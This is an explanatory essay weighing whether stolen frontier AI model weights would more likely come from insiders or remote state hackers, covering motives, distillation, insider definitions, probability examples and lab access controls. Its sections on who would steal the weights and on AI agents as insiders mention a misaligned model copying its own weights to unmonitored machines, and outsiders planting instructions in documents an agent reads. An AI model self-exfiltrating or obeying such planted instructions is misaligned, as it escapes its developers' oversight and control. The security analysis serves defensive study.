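# Insiders or outside hackers: the likelier route to stolen AI model weights

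## Model weights and why they are worth stealing

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. They start out random. Training software feeds the model huge amounts of text, images and code and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's predictions are good. The finished weights are stored in a very large file, and anyone with a copy of that file and the machines to run it can use the model. Companies that train models at or near the best current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called "frontier labs". They keep the weights of their strongest models secret.

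Security specialists disagree about how a thief would most likely steal a model's weights. Some expect the thief to be an employee who acts out of conviction or has been recruited by a foreign intelligence service. Others expect a state to break in over the internet without the knowing help of anyone at the company. No frontier lab has publicly confirmed the theft of weights that it was guarding closely, so both sides rely on indirect evidence.

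### What a thief gets

Weights are the most expensive part of an AI system to reproduce. The American research organisation RAND (2024) chose to study their protection because making them requires computing power, data and hard-won training methods all at once. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million to train and used thousands of years of graphics-chip time. Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Running a finished model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), so $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are old and leave out salaries and buildings, but they give an idea of how little someone who can skip the training would spend compared with the developer.

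A model's weights are stored in many places. Training clusters, the linked chips on which a model learns, save copies during the run, and engineers keep backups. Once a model is on sale, every group of inference servers (the machines that answer users) holds a copy in memory, and many of those machines belong to cloud companies. RAND assumed that a frontier model takes up terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to spot, and that customers need it online at nearly all hours, which makes it hard to isolate.

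Ordinary customers never handle the weights. They send a question to a server and get an answer back, and the developer controls everything in between. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists real-time classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, along with monitoring and access controls. All of these run on machines that Anthropic controls, so they don't protect a stolen copy run elsewhere. The only safeguard in the weights themselves is the model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests, and more training can remove it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) met the same problem with models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered the institute's testers, and warns that nobody can withdraw such a model once copies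 are in circulation.

A developer can cut off access to a model it hosts, but not to a stolen copy of the weights. In 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at outside data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them query models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The flaw left this route open for several weeks. Because the contractors could only use the models and never had the weights, Anthropic was able to shut them out within 90 minutes of receiving a tip.

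According to RAND, a thief who wants to use stolen weights still needs computing power and the model's architecture, the layout that tells a program how the numbers fit together, though an expert might work that out from the weights themselves. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, a podcast interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Nevo, the first author of the RAND study, added some skill in machine learning and called all of this "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights. That seems right for a government or a large company, but less so for a lone thief, because a terabyte of weights fills the memory of several of the largest AI chips. Someone with only a laptop could publish the file but could not run it.

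### Who would want them

States have the most to gain from stealing a model. Nevo thought a stolen model could put a country years further ahead than it would otherwise be. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, said China might use one to strengthen its military, write malware that is harder to detect, find unknown flaws in American systems, and speed up its own AI research.

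The commercial motive is weaker than it looks. Banerjee's short essay *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which its author calls hastily written, argues that a thief could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs and would undercut the thief. The developer could also prove the theft, for instance by training the model to give a telltale response to a secret phrase. A rival firm within reach of American courts would therefore have to use the model in secret.

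Criminals might sell the weights to a government. Banerjee imagines a price of $100 million or more but doubts the weights would be worth that much. Criminals could also keep the model and use it for fraud or hacking with its refusals removed. Ideologues, who believe that powerful AI should belong to everybody, might post the weights online. Banerjee thinks a state probably would not do that, because being known as the thief would cause it serious diplomatic harm. The essay also lists a misaligned model as a possible thief, since it could copy its own weights to machines nobody monitors.

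The value of stolen weights depends partly on how quickly open models catch up. AISI found in mid-2026 that the best openly published models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If open models keep catching up that quickly, a stolen model gives the thief only a few months' advantage over people using open ones. When Rodriguez raised a similar objection, Nevo replied that it depends on the thief's purpose. A country racing for economic advantage cares that a model will soon be out of date, but a group that wants to do something terrible needs only a model good enough to do it. That reply is less persuasive if open models reach the dangerous level soon afterwards. AISI declined to predict that they would, because two closed models of April 2026 had made unusually large jumps that open developers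 had yet to repeat.

The discount does not apply in the same way to models that a lab keeps to itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure in August 2026 that it was using an unreleased system, "Model 2", heavily for coding, longer autonomous tasks and generating data, and had no plans to release it. Banerjee sees decent value in stealing such a model if it greatly speeds up AI research itself, and perhaps less if it does not. A lagging country that stole one could use it to help develop the next generation of models.

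### Stolen ideas and distillation

Weight theft is easy to confuse with the theft of research ideas, such as architectures, training methods and the results of failed experiments. RAND considers these harder to protect than weights, because they take up little space and many staff need to know them. An engineer can memorize an architecture. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw details of its designs, and in 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. Neither case was about a copy of a frontier model. Ideas help a rival build a new model, provided it has the chips and data to train one. A thief who steals weights gets a finished model but, as Banerjee points out, learns little about how the developer made it.

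The other loss is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a better one so that it picks up some of the better model's abilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but they object when a competitor does it in bulk through false accounts. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported that this had happened to them. Lawfare cites Anthropic's count of 16 million exchanges with its Claude models across 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

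The US government took up the complaint on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had drawn billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The firms had reached the models partly through a grey market of resellers that hides where requests come from. The agencies called distillation the core of the firms' development strategy and said that it saved them a great deal of time and money. They also called the widely quoted figure of $5.6 million for DeepSeek's training spending misleading,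 because it leaves out the cost of the data.

Some of these claims deserve caution. The agencies list GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1, but R1 was already out in early 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. China's embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations of the same kind, according to TechRadar. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, made a more modest claim, quoted by Just Security, that distillation was "part of the reason" for the rapid progress of Chinese models. It seems well established that distillation is happening on a large scale, but much less clear how much of those models' quality comes from it.

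The motive to steal a model's weights is probably weaker when the model is on public sale, because Chinese firms can get so much by asking it questions. Distillation needs accounts and patience, and a firm that gets caught loses the accounts. Theft is riskier, since a spy who is caught goes to prison and an intelligence service that uses a rare hacking tool may never be able to use it again.

But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that distillers do not reproduce the full capabilities of American models, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The developer can also hinder distillers by blocking accounts or, as the three agencies recommend, by subtly altering its answers to suspected distillers. A thief with the weights faces no such interference and could distil from them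 without limit. The Cipher Brief's piece describes stealing a large unreleased model, then transferring its abilities into smaller ones that need fewer of the chips whose export to China Washington restricts.

Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query. Cheap distillation therefore reduces the motive to steal an older, released model but barely changes the motive to steal an internal one like Model 2. Banerjee suspects that a thief might get only one chance before the labs tightened their security. If so, a patient state would save its attempt for a model of the second kind.

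### The two routes

Whether the thief is an insider or an outside hacker, the theft ends in exfiltration, the movement of data out of an organisation without permission. An outside hacker must first get in, usually by exploiting flaws in software. Some of these are zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. One flaw is seldom enough, so attackers build exploit chains, which use several in sequence to gain control of a system. Stuxnet, the malicious program that wrecked centrifuges at Iranian nuclear facilities, used at least four zero-days.

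The most important attackers here are state-sponsored hacking groups, which work for a government or under its protection and may pursue the same targets for years. In August 2026, the NSA and FBI warned about one of them, QTFY, a China-linked group that targets military systems and critical infrastructure (NSA, 2026).

People who fear insiders most argue that an employee may already have the access a hacker must gain. A bribe, a threat or an appeal to principle could cost very little compared with what the weights are worth. In Nevo's example, 50 employees can read the full weights, and their chief executive is 98% sure that each is honest. The chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is nearly two-thirds. This result depends heavily on the starting figure, for which Nevo had no data. At 99.9% confidence in each person, the risk falls to about 5%. The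 calculation also treats the 50 as independent and assumes that a willing thief succeeds.

People who think remote hacking is the likelier route answer that anyone recruiting an insider has to find the right person, who may refuse or go to the police, while a hacking team can work from its own country and try again after each failure. Nevo gave evidence for this side too, calling the software labs use to train and run their models "shockingly insecure" and the product of an industry in a hurry. He also pointed to a Chinese regulation that requires any researcher or organisation with a presence in China to report newly found flaws to the government, which he said passes them to its own hackers. He did not choose between the routes, and said that security is roughly a weakest-link game in which an attacker will use whichever way in the defender has neglected.

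The labs do not currently promise to stop the most capable insiders or outside hackers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report of 4 December that security reviews put both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-step scale of defences, enough to keep out criminal gangs but not governments. Anthropic disputes the reviews and says that RAND carried them out without access to its internal systems. But in its own risk report of August 2026, Anthropic says its current safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel chains of zero-days.

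## What counts as an insider attack, and what "likeliest" means

Security bodies do not agree on who is an insider, and several have widened the term over the past twenty years. Carnegie Mellon University (2006) described a study with the US Secret Service that covered only current and former staff and contractors who had "intentionally exceeded or misused" their access. The university's *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (2020) extends the definition to people who do harm by accident. Until May 2023, NPSA, the British government's authority on protective security, called people insiders only if they exploited their access or meant to. It now counts anyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, reasoning that honest staff can cause losses too.

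CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* similarly says that an insider may do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", so an employee who clicks a link in a phishing email (a fake message meant to steal passwords or install malicious software) is an accidental insider threat.

Broad definitions like these suit a company that wants to cut every kind of loss its staff might cause. They help little in deciding whether a thief is more likely to be an employee or a foreign hacker, because a foreign hacker who fools an employee belongs to both groups. Gates (2008) argued in *Defining the Insider Threat* that the lack of a consistent definition was holding back research on detecting insiders.

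### Two tests

In an insider attack, someone the organisation knowingly gave access to the weights, or to the systems that hold them, knowingly takes part in the theft. In an external attack, nobody with authorised access knowingly takes part. A hybrid attack involves both a knowing insider and technical work by outsiders. A bribe alone does not make an attack hybrid, so an employee who copies the weights for money counts as an insider, whoever pays.

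To count as an insider, a person has to know that they are misusing their access, but they need not know who benefits. RAND points out that recruiters can lie about who they are and what they want, so an employee may believe they are helping a campaign for openness when they are working for a state. That employee is still an insider, but someone who has been fooled into thinking that what they are doing is legitimate is not.

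| Case | Authorised access? | Knowing part in the theft? | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee tricked into giving up a password | Yes | No | External |
| Contractor who copies the weights | Yes | Yes | Insider |
| Cloud provider's technician who copies them | Yes, through the provider | Yes | Insider |
| Customer with early access who takes them | Only if the lab shared the weights | Yes | Insider if so, otherwise external |
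| Remote worker hired under a false identity | Yes | Yes | Insider |
| Ex-employee whose account still works | Not any more | Yes | External |
| AI agent with internal permissions | Yes | Hard to say | Borderline |

Contractors are easy to classify as insiders. SecurityInfoWatch's *Why CISA's New Insider Threat Guidance Is a Call to Action* describes a $400 million "insider breach" at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, in which criminals bribed overseas support agents to steal customer data. Outsiders planned the theft, but they relied on people who had access and knowingly helped.

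The cloud technician is harder to classify, because the lab neither employs nor vets them. Verizon's *VERIS Actors*, part of the telecoms company's 2024 report on data breaches, classes contractors as internal actors but hosting providers as "partners", a separate group, and holds a partner responsible only if it started the incident. The technician still passes both tests, because the lab chose to put its weights on machines that the provider's staff can reach. A hacker who breaks into the provider without a willing helper there is an external attacker.

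Whether a customer counts as an insider depends on what the lab gave them. An ordinary customer who breaks into the servers is an outside hacker. But if a lab shares the weights themselves, as Meta did with its LLaMA model before it leaked in 2023, a recipient who passes them on is an insider.

Carrier Management (2026) includes job candidates "who are not who they claim to be" among today's insider threats. The company decided to hire such a person and give them an account, even though it was tricked into doing so. From the first day on, it has to catch them in the same way as any other dishonest employee. When an outsider tricks an employee into giving up a password, the company has made no such decision about the thief. RAND draws the same line, listing planted candidates with bribery and extortion, and tricked staff under stolen credentials.

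The official definitions differ most clearly on former employees. CISA and NPSA count anyone who "had" access as an insider, while Verizon lists former employees as external. By the first test Verizon is right, because their permission ended with the job, even if nobody closed the account. Admittedly, the classification can then depend on timing alone, since the same person copying the same file a week earlier, while still employed, would count as an insider.

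### AI agents as insiders

AI agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) that the models labs use internally often have access to training systems, security controls and the weights themselves. If an employee tells an agent to copy the weights, that is an insider attack, and the agent is a tool. If an outsider slips instructions into a document that the agent reads, the attack is external, just as it would be if the outsider had tricked an employee. An agent that takes the weights without anyone asking it to is harder to classify.

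Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, would call that agent an insider. For them, insider risk requires only authorised access and a harmful action, intended or not, and a model can meet both conditions. They say most existing US government definitions refer to "a person", so programmes built on them may miss AI models. The behaviours they list from research settings include self-exfiltration, in which a model tries to copy its own weights elsewhere. They also caution that a model may not behave in ordinary use as it does in an artificial test.

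Official texts also differ on whether AI models count as insiders. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as Delaney and colleagues report, asks companies to guard against insiders, including models that steal weights or commit sabotage. CISA revised its guide to insider threats on 9 September 2026, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI is about people using it to manipulate or deceive. Rex Booth, the head of security at the software company SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that insider threats now include AI agents.

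Delaney and colleagues treat misbehaving AI and human insiders as two separate threats, either of which could end with a copy of the weights outside the company. That seems the better choice for comparing employees with foreign hackers, partly because the evidence differs. A lab learns about its staff from vetting and records of security violations, and about its models from staged opportunities to misbehave and logs of what they did. It is also hard to establish what a model "knew" in the sense of the second test. And if AI agents counted as insiders, the insider total could rise even if employees were as trustworthy as before.

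### How the definition changes the winner

Outsiders were behind 88% of breaches in Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), its latest annual Data Breach Investigations Report, and internal actors were involved in 12%. Many of the internal cases were mistakes or careless shortcuts. Privilege misuse, which Verizon's *Data Breach Digest* explains as trusted people using their access in an "inappropriate or malicious manner", made up 3% of breaches, according to the *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). By contrast, people unintentionally contributed to 62% of breaches.

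Depending on what counts as an insider attack, the insider share of one year's breaches could be about 3%, 12% or as much as 62%. The lowest figure is closest to the two tests. Following CISA and counting unwitting staff could give insiders a majority in the same data, even though hackers carried out most of these attacks.

A change in record-keeping had a similar effect in the 2024 edition. The internal share of breaches rose from 20% to 35% in a year, partly because new contributors to Verizon's data recorded breaches that companies must disclose by law. But 73% of the internal cases were errors, such as sending data to the wrong recipient. Without those errors, internal actors account for about 9% of all breaches.

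Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) deliberately includes outsiders who use stolen passwords in its count of insider incidents. The study, sponsored by the insider-risk software company DTEX, covers 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations. It attributes 53% of them to negligence, 27% to malicious insiders and 20% to stolen credentials. By the two tests, the stolen-credential incidents are external attacks, and most negligence is not theft. Among the deliberate incidents, malicious insiders outnumber outsiders with stolen credentials. But this is weak evidence that insiders attack more often, because the counting rule set out in *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) has no category for outsiders who get in through a software flaw without stealing a password.

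All of these figures describe ordinary breaches at ordinary organisations. They are much better evidence of how much a count depends on its definition than of who would steal a frontier model.

### Four meanings of "likeliest"

People who agree on the definition may still disagree about which route is likelier, because they mean different things by "likelier". Some mean the route that is cheapest for a given attacker. RAND warns against judging this from price estimates alone. One might estimate that a way to take over a Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can reuse it at little extra cost. A gang without one has to pay the full price, so the two may prefer different routes into the same lab.

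Others mean the route that attackers try most often. A security team that deals with phishing emails every day probably has this meaning in mind. Attackers may favour a method just because it takes few resources and carries little risk, even though it nearly always fails.

A third meaning is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. RAND asked experts to score the feasibility of 38 attack methods, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), for each of five classes of attacker. The classes are ranked by "operational capacity" from OC1, amateurs, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Eight of the methods were probably infeasible for the three lower classes but feasible for at least one of the upper two, so the chance of success depends a good deal on who is attacking. The experts' opinions varied little on ordinary digital attacks but widely on bribery, extortion and other methods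 that work through people.

These scores are not the chances of losing a frontier model, because RAND's experts usually imagined an average technology company with only basic defences. They also counted an attack as a success if it directly helped the thief get closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. The scores also allow for whether an attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and risk.

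Finally, "likeliest" can mean most likely to cause the first successful theft. This depends on how many attempts are made and how often they succeed. This meaning matters most to a lab because it cannot recall its weights after the first theft.

### A worked example

If attackers make *n* independent attempts by one route in a year, each with a probability *p* of success, the chance that all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Nevo's calculation about 50 employees has the same form, with people in place of attempts.

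The following numbers are invented. A lab faces two insider attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success, and thirty remote attempts, each with a 1% chance:

- Insider route: 1 − 0.9^2 = 19%
- Remote route: 1 − 0.99^30 = 26%

An insider attempt is ten times as likely to succeed as a remote one, yet the lab is more likely to lose its weights to a remote attack during the year. If attempts arrive at random at these rates, the chance that the first theft is remote is 0.3 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 60%.

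Given the same numbers, an attacker who expects to get only one chance would choose an insider, with a 10% chance of success, over hacking, with 1%. A spy agency can therefore prefer insiders even though the lab has more to fear from hackers, because the lab has to withstand every attacker's attempts, while the agency plans only its own.

The lab's defences matter just as much. If better software security cuts the success rate of each remote attempt from 1% to 0.5%, the remote figure falls to 14% and the insider route becomes the likelier one. The insider route also becomes likelier if the number of remote attempts drops from thirty to twenty, which lowers the remote figure to 18%.

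The definition of an attempt also matters. A recruiter's approaches to ten employees could count as one attempt or ten, and a phishing campaign of a thousand emails could count as one attempt or a thousand. Counting each approach or email separately gives more attempts and a lower success rate per attempt. The yearly figure stays the same as long as both numbers use the same unit, but combining a success rate per operation with a count of emails would give a meaningless result.

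Breach statistics cannot supply the success rates. Tony Martin-Vegue explains in an appendix to the 2026 Verizon report that the data leave out attacks that failed or that nobody noticed, so a method's share of recorded breaches is not the probability of suffering one. In the invented example, about 60% of thefts over many years would be remote, and someone who saw only the thefts might wrongly conclude that remote attempts are more likely to succeed.

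The independence assumption is the weakest part of the calculation. Remote attempts on one lab all target the same network, so they may tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the network has a serious hidden weakness, and that each remote attempt has a 10% chance of success if the weakness exists and no chance otherwise. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance of a remote theft during the year falls to 0.1 × (1 − 0.9^30), or about 10%, well below the insider route's 19%. Insider attempts can be linked too. If both insider attempts depend on the same careless access rule and would succeed or fail together, the insider figure also falls to 10%, and the two routes are almost equally likely.

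A failed attempt can also change the odds of later ones. Hackers may learn from their failures. If the second fifteen remote attempts each have a 2% chance instead of 1%, the yearly figure rises from 26% to 36%. A failed recruitment may have the opposite effect, because an employee who reports it alerts the lab. If that cuts the second insider's chance from 10% to 2%, the insider figure falls from 19% to 12%.

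## Does an insider start closer to the weights?

A thief who starts close to the weights has fewer chances to fail. Written out as premises, the argument for insiders goes like this:

1. Some employees already have access that an outsider would have to win.
2. A thief can recruit some employees for less than an intrusion would cost.
3. A recruited employee can copy the weights before anyone steps in.
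4. So the thief is more likely to be an insider.

The argument for hacking has one more premise:

1. States already own hacking tools and employ hacking teams, so attacking one more target costs them little.
2. Hackers can attack from abroad again and again at low risk to themselves.
3. A lab depends on suppliers and software that it does not control.
4. A hacker who takes over an employee's account gains that employee's access.
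5. So the thief is more likely to be a hacker.

Insider theft requires one person who both has access to the weights and is willing to steal them, but the argument for insiders establishes only that a lab has some people with access and some who are willing. In a hypothetical lab with 3,000 employees, suppose 100 can copy the weights and 1% of all employees, or 30 people, would steal them for the right offer. If willingness is unrelated to access, on average only one of those 30 has access, and the recruiter has to find that person.

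The argument for hacking also has a gap, because a state can attack cheaply and often and still fail every time if no stolen account or flaw in a supplier's software gives it access to the weights. Prices and the risk of exposure matter to both arguments, but access comes first, since nobody would pay much for the help of an employee who can't reach the weights.

### Who can reach the weights

Most employees outside the technical teams probably have little more access to the weights than customers do. A lawyer or salesperson at a lab uses the model through a chat window and never handles the weights file, and neither did the contractors who got into Mythos Preview.

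A salesperson does have a company laptop, an account on the internal network and a pass to the building. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists "privilege escalation", or finding a way to expand limited access, among six routes to the weights. But a salesperson who tries this has to hack, starting from roughly the same position as a foreign hacker who has just broken into a salesperson's laptop, and the hacker is probably better at expanding that access.

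Researchers start much closer to the weights because they train models further and study their inner workings. How close depends on the lab's defences. At security level 2 (SL2) on RAND's five-level scale, the whole development team can have access, and researchers may copy the weights to another server inside the company. At SL3, nobody can read the weights directly in ordinary work. Researchers use functions that the security team has checked, or run their own code on a server that limits how much data comes out. Those who need more freedom work in a closed room, on a network with no outside connections, and leave without the data.

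These levels are recommendations, and a lab cannot adopt SL3 just by changing its permissions. RAND acknowledges that many existing ways of working, including popular software for debugging models and studying their internals, give the user full access to the weights. Until a lab replaces those tools, some of its researchers can still read the whole file.

Infrastructure administrators are closest to the weights. Somebody has to copy the weights when a lab opens a new data centre or puts another copy of a model into service. At SL3, no more than 20 people could do this, and several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, would have to approve each copy. Some engineers also maintain the code that controls access, and they may be able to get to the weights without permission to read them by changing that code. RAND therefore wants at least two people to approve every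 update to it.

Most staff therefore cannot simply copy the file, because they have no permission, the software gives them results but keeps the weights on the server, or a colleague has to agree first. But labs have sometimes been careless. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American federal agencies, had heard of people at AI labs running experiments with models on laptops without proper supervision. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, said in the talk *Security* (2025) that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. Neither source identifies the models, but they may have been smaller than the ones a state would most want, since a file of a terabyte or more would fill the storage on many laptops.

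Thiergart also estimated that most frontier labs were somewhere between finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3. The disputed security reviews reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Researchers are supposed to lose direct access to the weights at SL3, so a rating of "just below SL3" doesn't establish whether a typical researcher at these companies could copy the file.

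### How many people should have access?

The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about how far labs should cut access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the lab cut the number of authorised people aggressively, for instance to the "low tens". Others said that such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or not worth the drawbacks. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that in 2024 hundreds of people had access even at the labs that took security most seriously. He thought this was far too many, though he accepted that developers, infrastructure engineers and researchers needed some form of access to do their jobs.

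The number of people with authorised access matters a great deal if dishonest staff are the main worry. By Nevo's method, a lab that is 99.9% sure that each person is honest has a 26% chance of at least one thief among 300 authorised people, but only a 2% chance among 20. The same arithmetic applies to hackers who need to take over just one authorised account, because 20 accounts give them far fewer targets than 300.

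The main objection to strict limits is that they slow work down. Thiergart said that the extreme separation of information typical of American government programmes would reduce AI labs' productivity too much. OpenAI has tried something similar. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, citing the Financial Times, says that only staff cleared for the project that became the o1 model could discuss it in shared offices. "You either had everything or nothing," one person said of the rules, which the company later refined. But those rules mostly protected ideas, and it should be easier to keep researchers away from weights they can use through a server than from ideas they need to understand.

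RAND settled on different limits for different kinds of access at SL3. Up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights with limited output, up to 50 could work with them in the closed room, and up to 20 could copy them. If nobody belonged to two groups, that would be 170 people, far more than the low tens, though the number who could copy the weights would be within that range. The two camps may disagree less than it seems, since someone can want very few people to be able to copy the weights and still let many more work with them.

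Since then the labs have described their access rules but not how many people have access. In May 2025 Anthropic said that any employee who needs the weights must sign in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and that the permission soon expires. It also said it was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls. In a February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic added that only approved company devices can sign in to systems that hold weights.

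OpenAI has similar rules. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes time-limited permissions for researchers and a requirement that several people approve access to unreleased weights. Futurism, also citing the Financial Times, says the company has been reducing the number of employees who can see sensitive information. OpenAI itself promises "continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its models. None of these sources gives the number of people with access, so the best public figure is still Nevo's "hundreds", which is more than two years old.

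Temporary permissions also make it harder to interpret a count of people with access. Three people might have access at a given time while 300 could request it. Anthropic accounts for this in its definition of a "sophisticated insider", which is based on access rather than technical skill. The term covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access to them.

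Anthropic's safeguards do not cover these insiders, who start near the weights. Among insiders, the company claims to be protected only against "basic" ones, who start farther away. This is good evidence that starting near the weights is a real advantage. It does not show that these insiders are a bigger threat than foreign hackers, because Anthropic also excludes the most capable of those hackers.

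### Can a stolen account replace a recruit?

Computers check passwords, keys and devices, but can't easily verify who is typing. If a hacker can take over a researcher's account, a spy agency may not need to recruit the researcher. RAND accepts much of this reasoning, and says that controls against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who "masquerade as insiders". It gives the example of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. The breach there began when attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, so they didn't have to bribe the employee. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee hadn't installed the update.

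At a lab where hundreds of people can read the weights, a stolen account is nearly as useful to a hacker as a recruited employee. The hacker needs only one of those accounts and doesn't have to approach its owner, who might refuse or report the attempt.

At a better defended lab, a stolen password is much less useful. Anthropic says it rejects requests from outside approved networks even if the password is valid, and requires staff with privileged cloud accounts to sign in again every hour. A hacker would probably have to take over the employee's computer and work through it. Even then, someone else would have to approve the request.

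An employee can also enter places that a hacker with a stolen account cannot. OpenAI uses fingerprint scanners at some of its offices and keeps its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet, according to Maginative. An employee with clearance can use those computers in person. Hackers do sometimes reach computers of this kind. RAND cites a count by the security company ESET of 17 malware families that did so through USB devices over 15 years, and ESET suspected that states were behind all of them. That is a small number, though it includes only the malware that somebody found.

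Employees also know which copy of a model is current, who approves what, and which requests look normal. A hacker has to find this out, and may set off an alarm while looking. But an intruder can learn a lot by reading a company's internal messages, as someone did at OpenAI in 2023. An employee's knowledge probably saves a thief weeks or months, though a patient hacking team can spend that long learning the same things. The hackers behind the SolarWinds campaign, whom investigators linked to Russian intelligence, got into some 200 organisations through a software update. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the hackers had about 14 months inside before anyone caught them.

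Colleagues' trust is harder for a hacker to replicate. An engineer who gives a teammate a sensible reason to approve access will often get it. A hacker can send the same request from the engineer's account, but the attempt may fail if the teammate mentions it to the engineer in person.

An insider's colleagues may also notice that something is wrong. RAND cites a US defence department report on employees convicted of taking data out of their organisations. In almost 40% of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This only slightly weakens the claim that insiders can act without anyone catching them in time, because the report covers only people who were caught, and colleagues may have noticed the behaviour only after the theft.

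Hackers can take over several accounts at once. This matters most where a lab uses multi-party authorisation, which requires more than one person to approve a sensitive action. Suppose 20 people can request or approve access, and each has a 1% chance of being willing to steal. The chance that at least one is willing is 18%, but the chance that at least two are is under 2%. Now suppose a hacker also has an 18% chance of taking over one account. All 20 people use the same laptops and software, so whatever worked on one may work on another. If the hacker can then take over a second account half the time, requiring a second person lowers the risk only to 9%.

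These numbers are invented, but the risk they illustrate is real. At SL4, RAND recommends waiting at least 24 hours before any change to the code that guards the weights takes effect, because someone who controlled several employees' devices could otherwise propose and approve a change overnight. The calculation also overstates how much protection the approval rule gives, because a dishonest engineer could get approval from an honest colleague who doesn't look closely at requests.

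Under a rule like Anthropic's, an employee who requests the weights has to give their name and a reason, which may deter someone who could lose their career at the lab. A hacker has no career there to lose, and can send the request from a stolen account under the employee's name.

Account takeover looks like a good substitute for recruitment at a lab where many people can read the weights, but a poor one where the weights are kept in closed rooms and access requires careful approval. As a lab improves its defences, a hacker gets less from any one stolen account. This gives a spy agency more reason to recruit an insider, but fewer people are worth recruiting.

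But hackers do not always need an employee's account, because they can attack the software that the lab's controls run on. RAND describes how flaws in Ray, a framework that many leading AI companies use to run their models, let attackers tamper with models and get at sensitive data. Anthropic counts software libraries, development tools and cloud providers among the ways attackers can get in. It requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, but depends on them to apply those controls properly. Cutting the number of authorised employees from 300 to 20 would do very little to stop such attacks.

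## What each route costs the attacker

A government that wants a lab's weights has to weigh the money and time each route would take, and the risk of exposure. Hacking is easier to price because several companies that trade in exploits publish what they will pay.

### What brokers offer for exploits

Exploit brokers buy working attacks from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments. They pay the most for attacks on phones. *Edge Under Siege*, a 2026 report from the security company TrendAI, lists an offer of $5 million to $7 million from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, for an exploit chain that takes over an iPhone without the owner tapping on anything. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reports that Crowdfense offered up to $9 million in 2024 for a chain that arrives by text message. SecurityWeek also reported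 that Operation Zero, a Russian broker, has advertised $20 million, although its chief executive suggested that rivals also paid more than their public lists implied. Apple buys flaws to fix them, and pays less. Schneier (2025), in *Apple’s Bug Bounty Program*, quotes its announcement of a $2 million top award, which bonuses can more than double.

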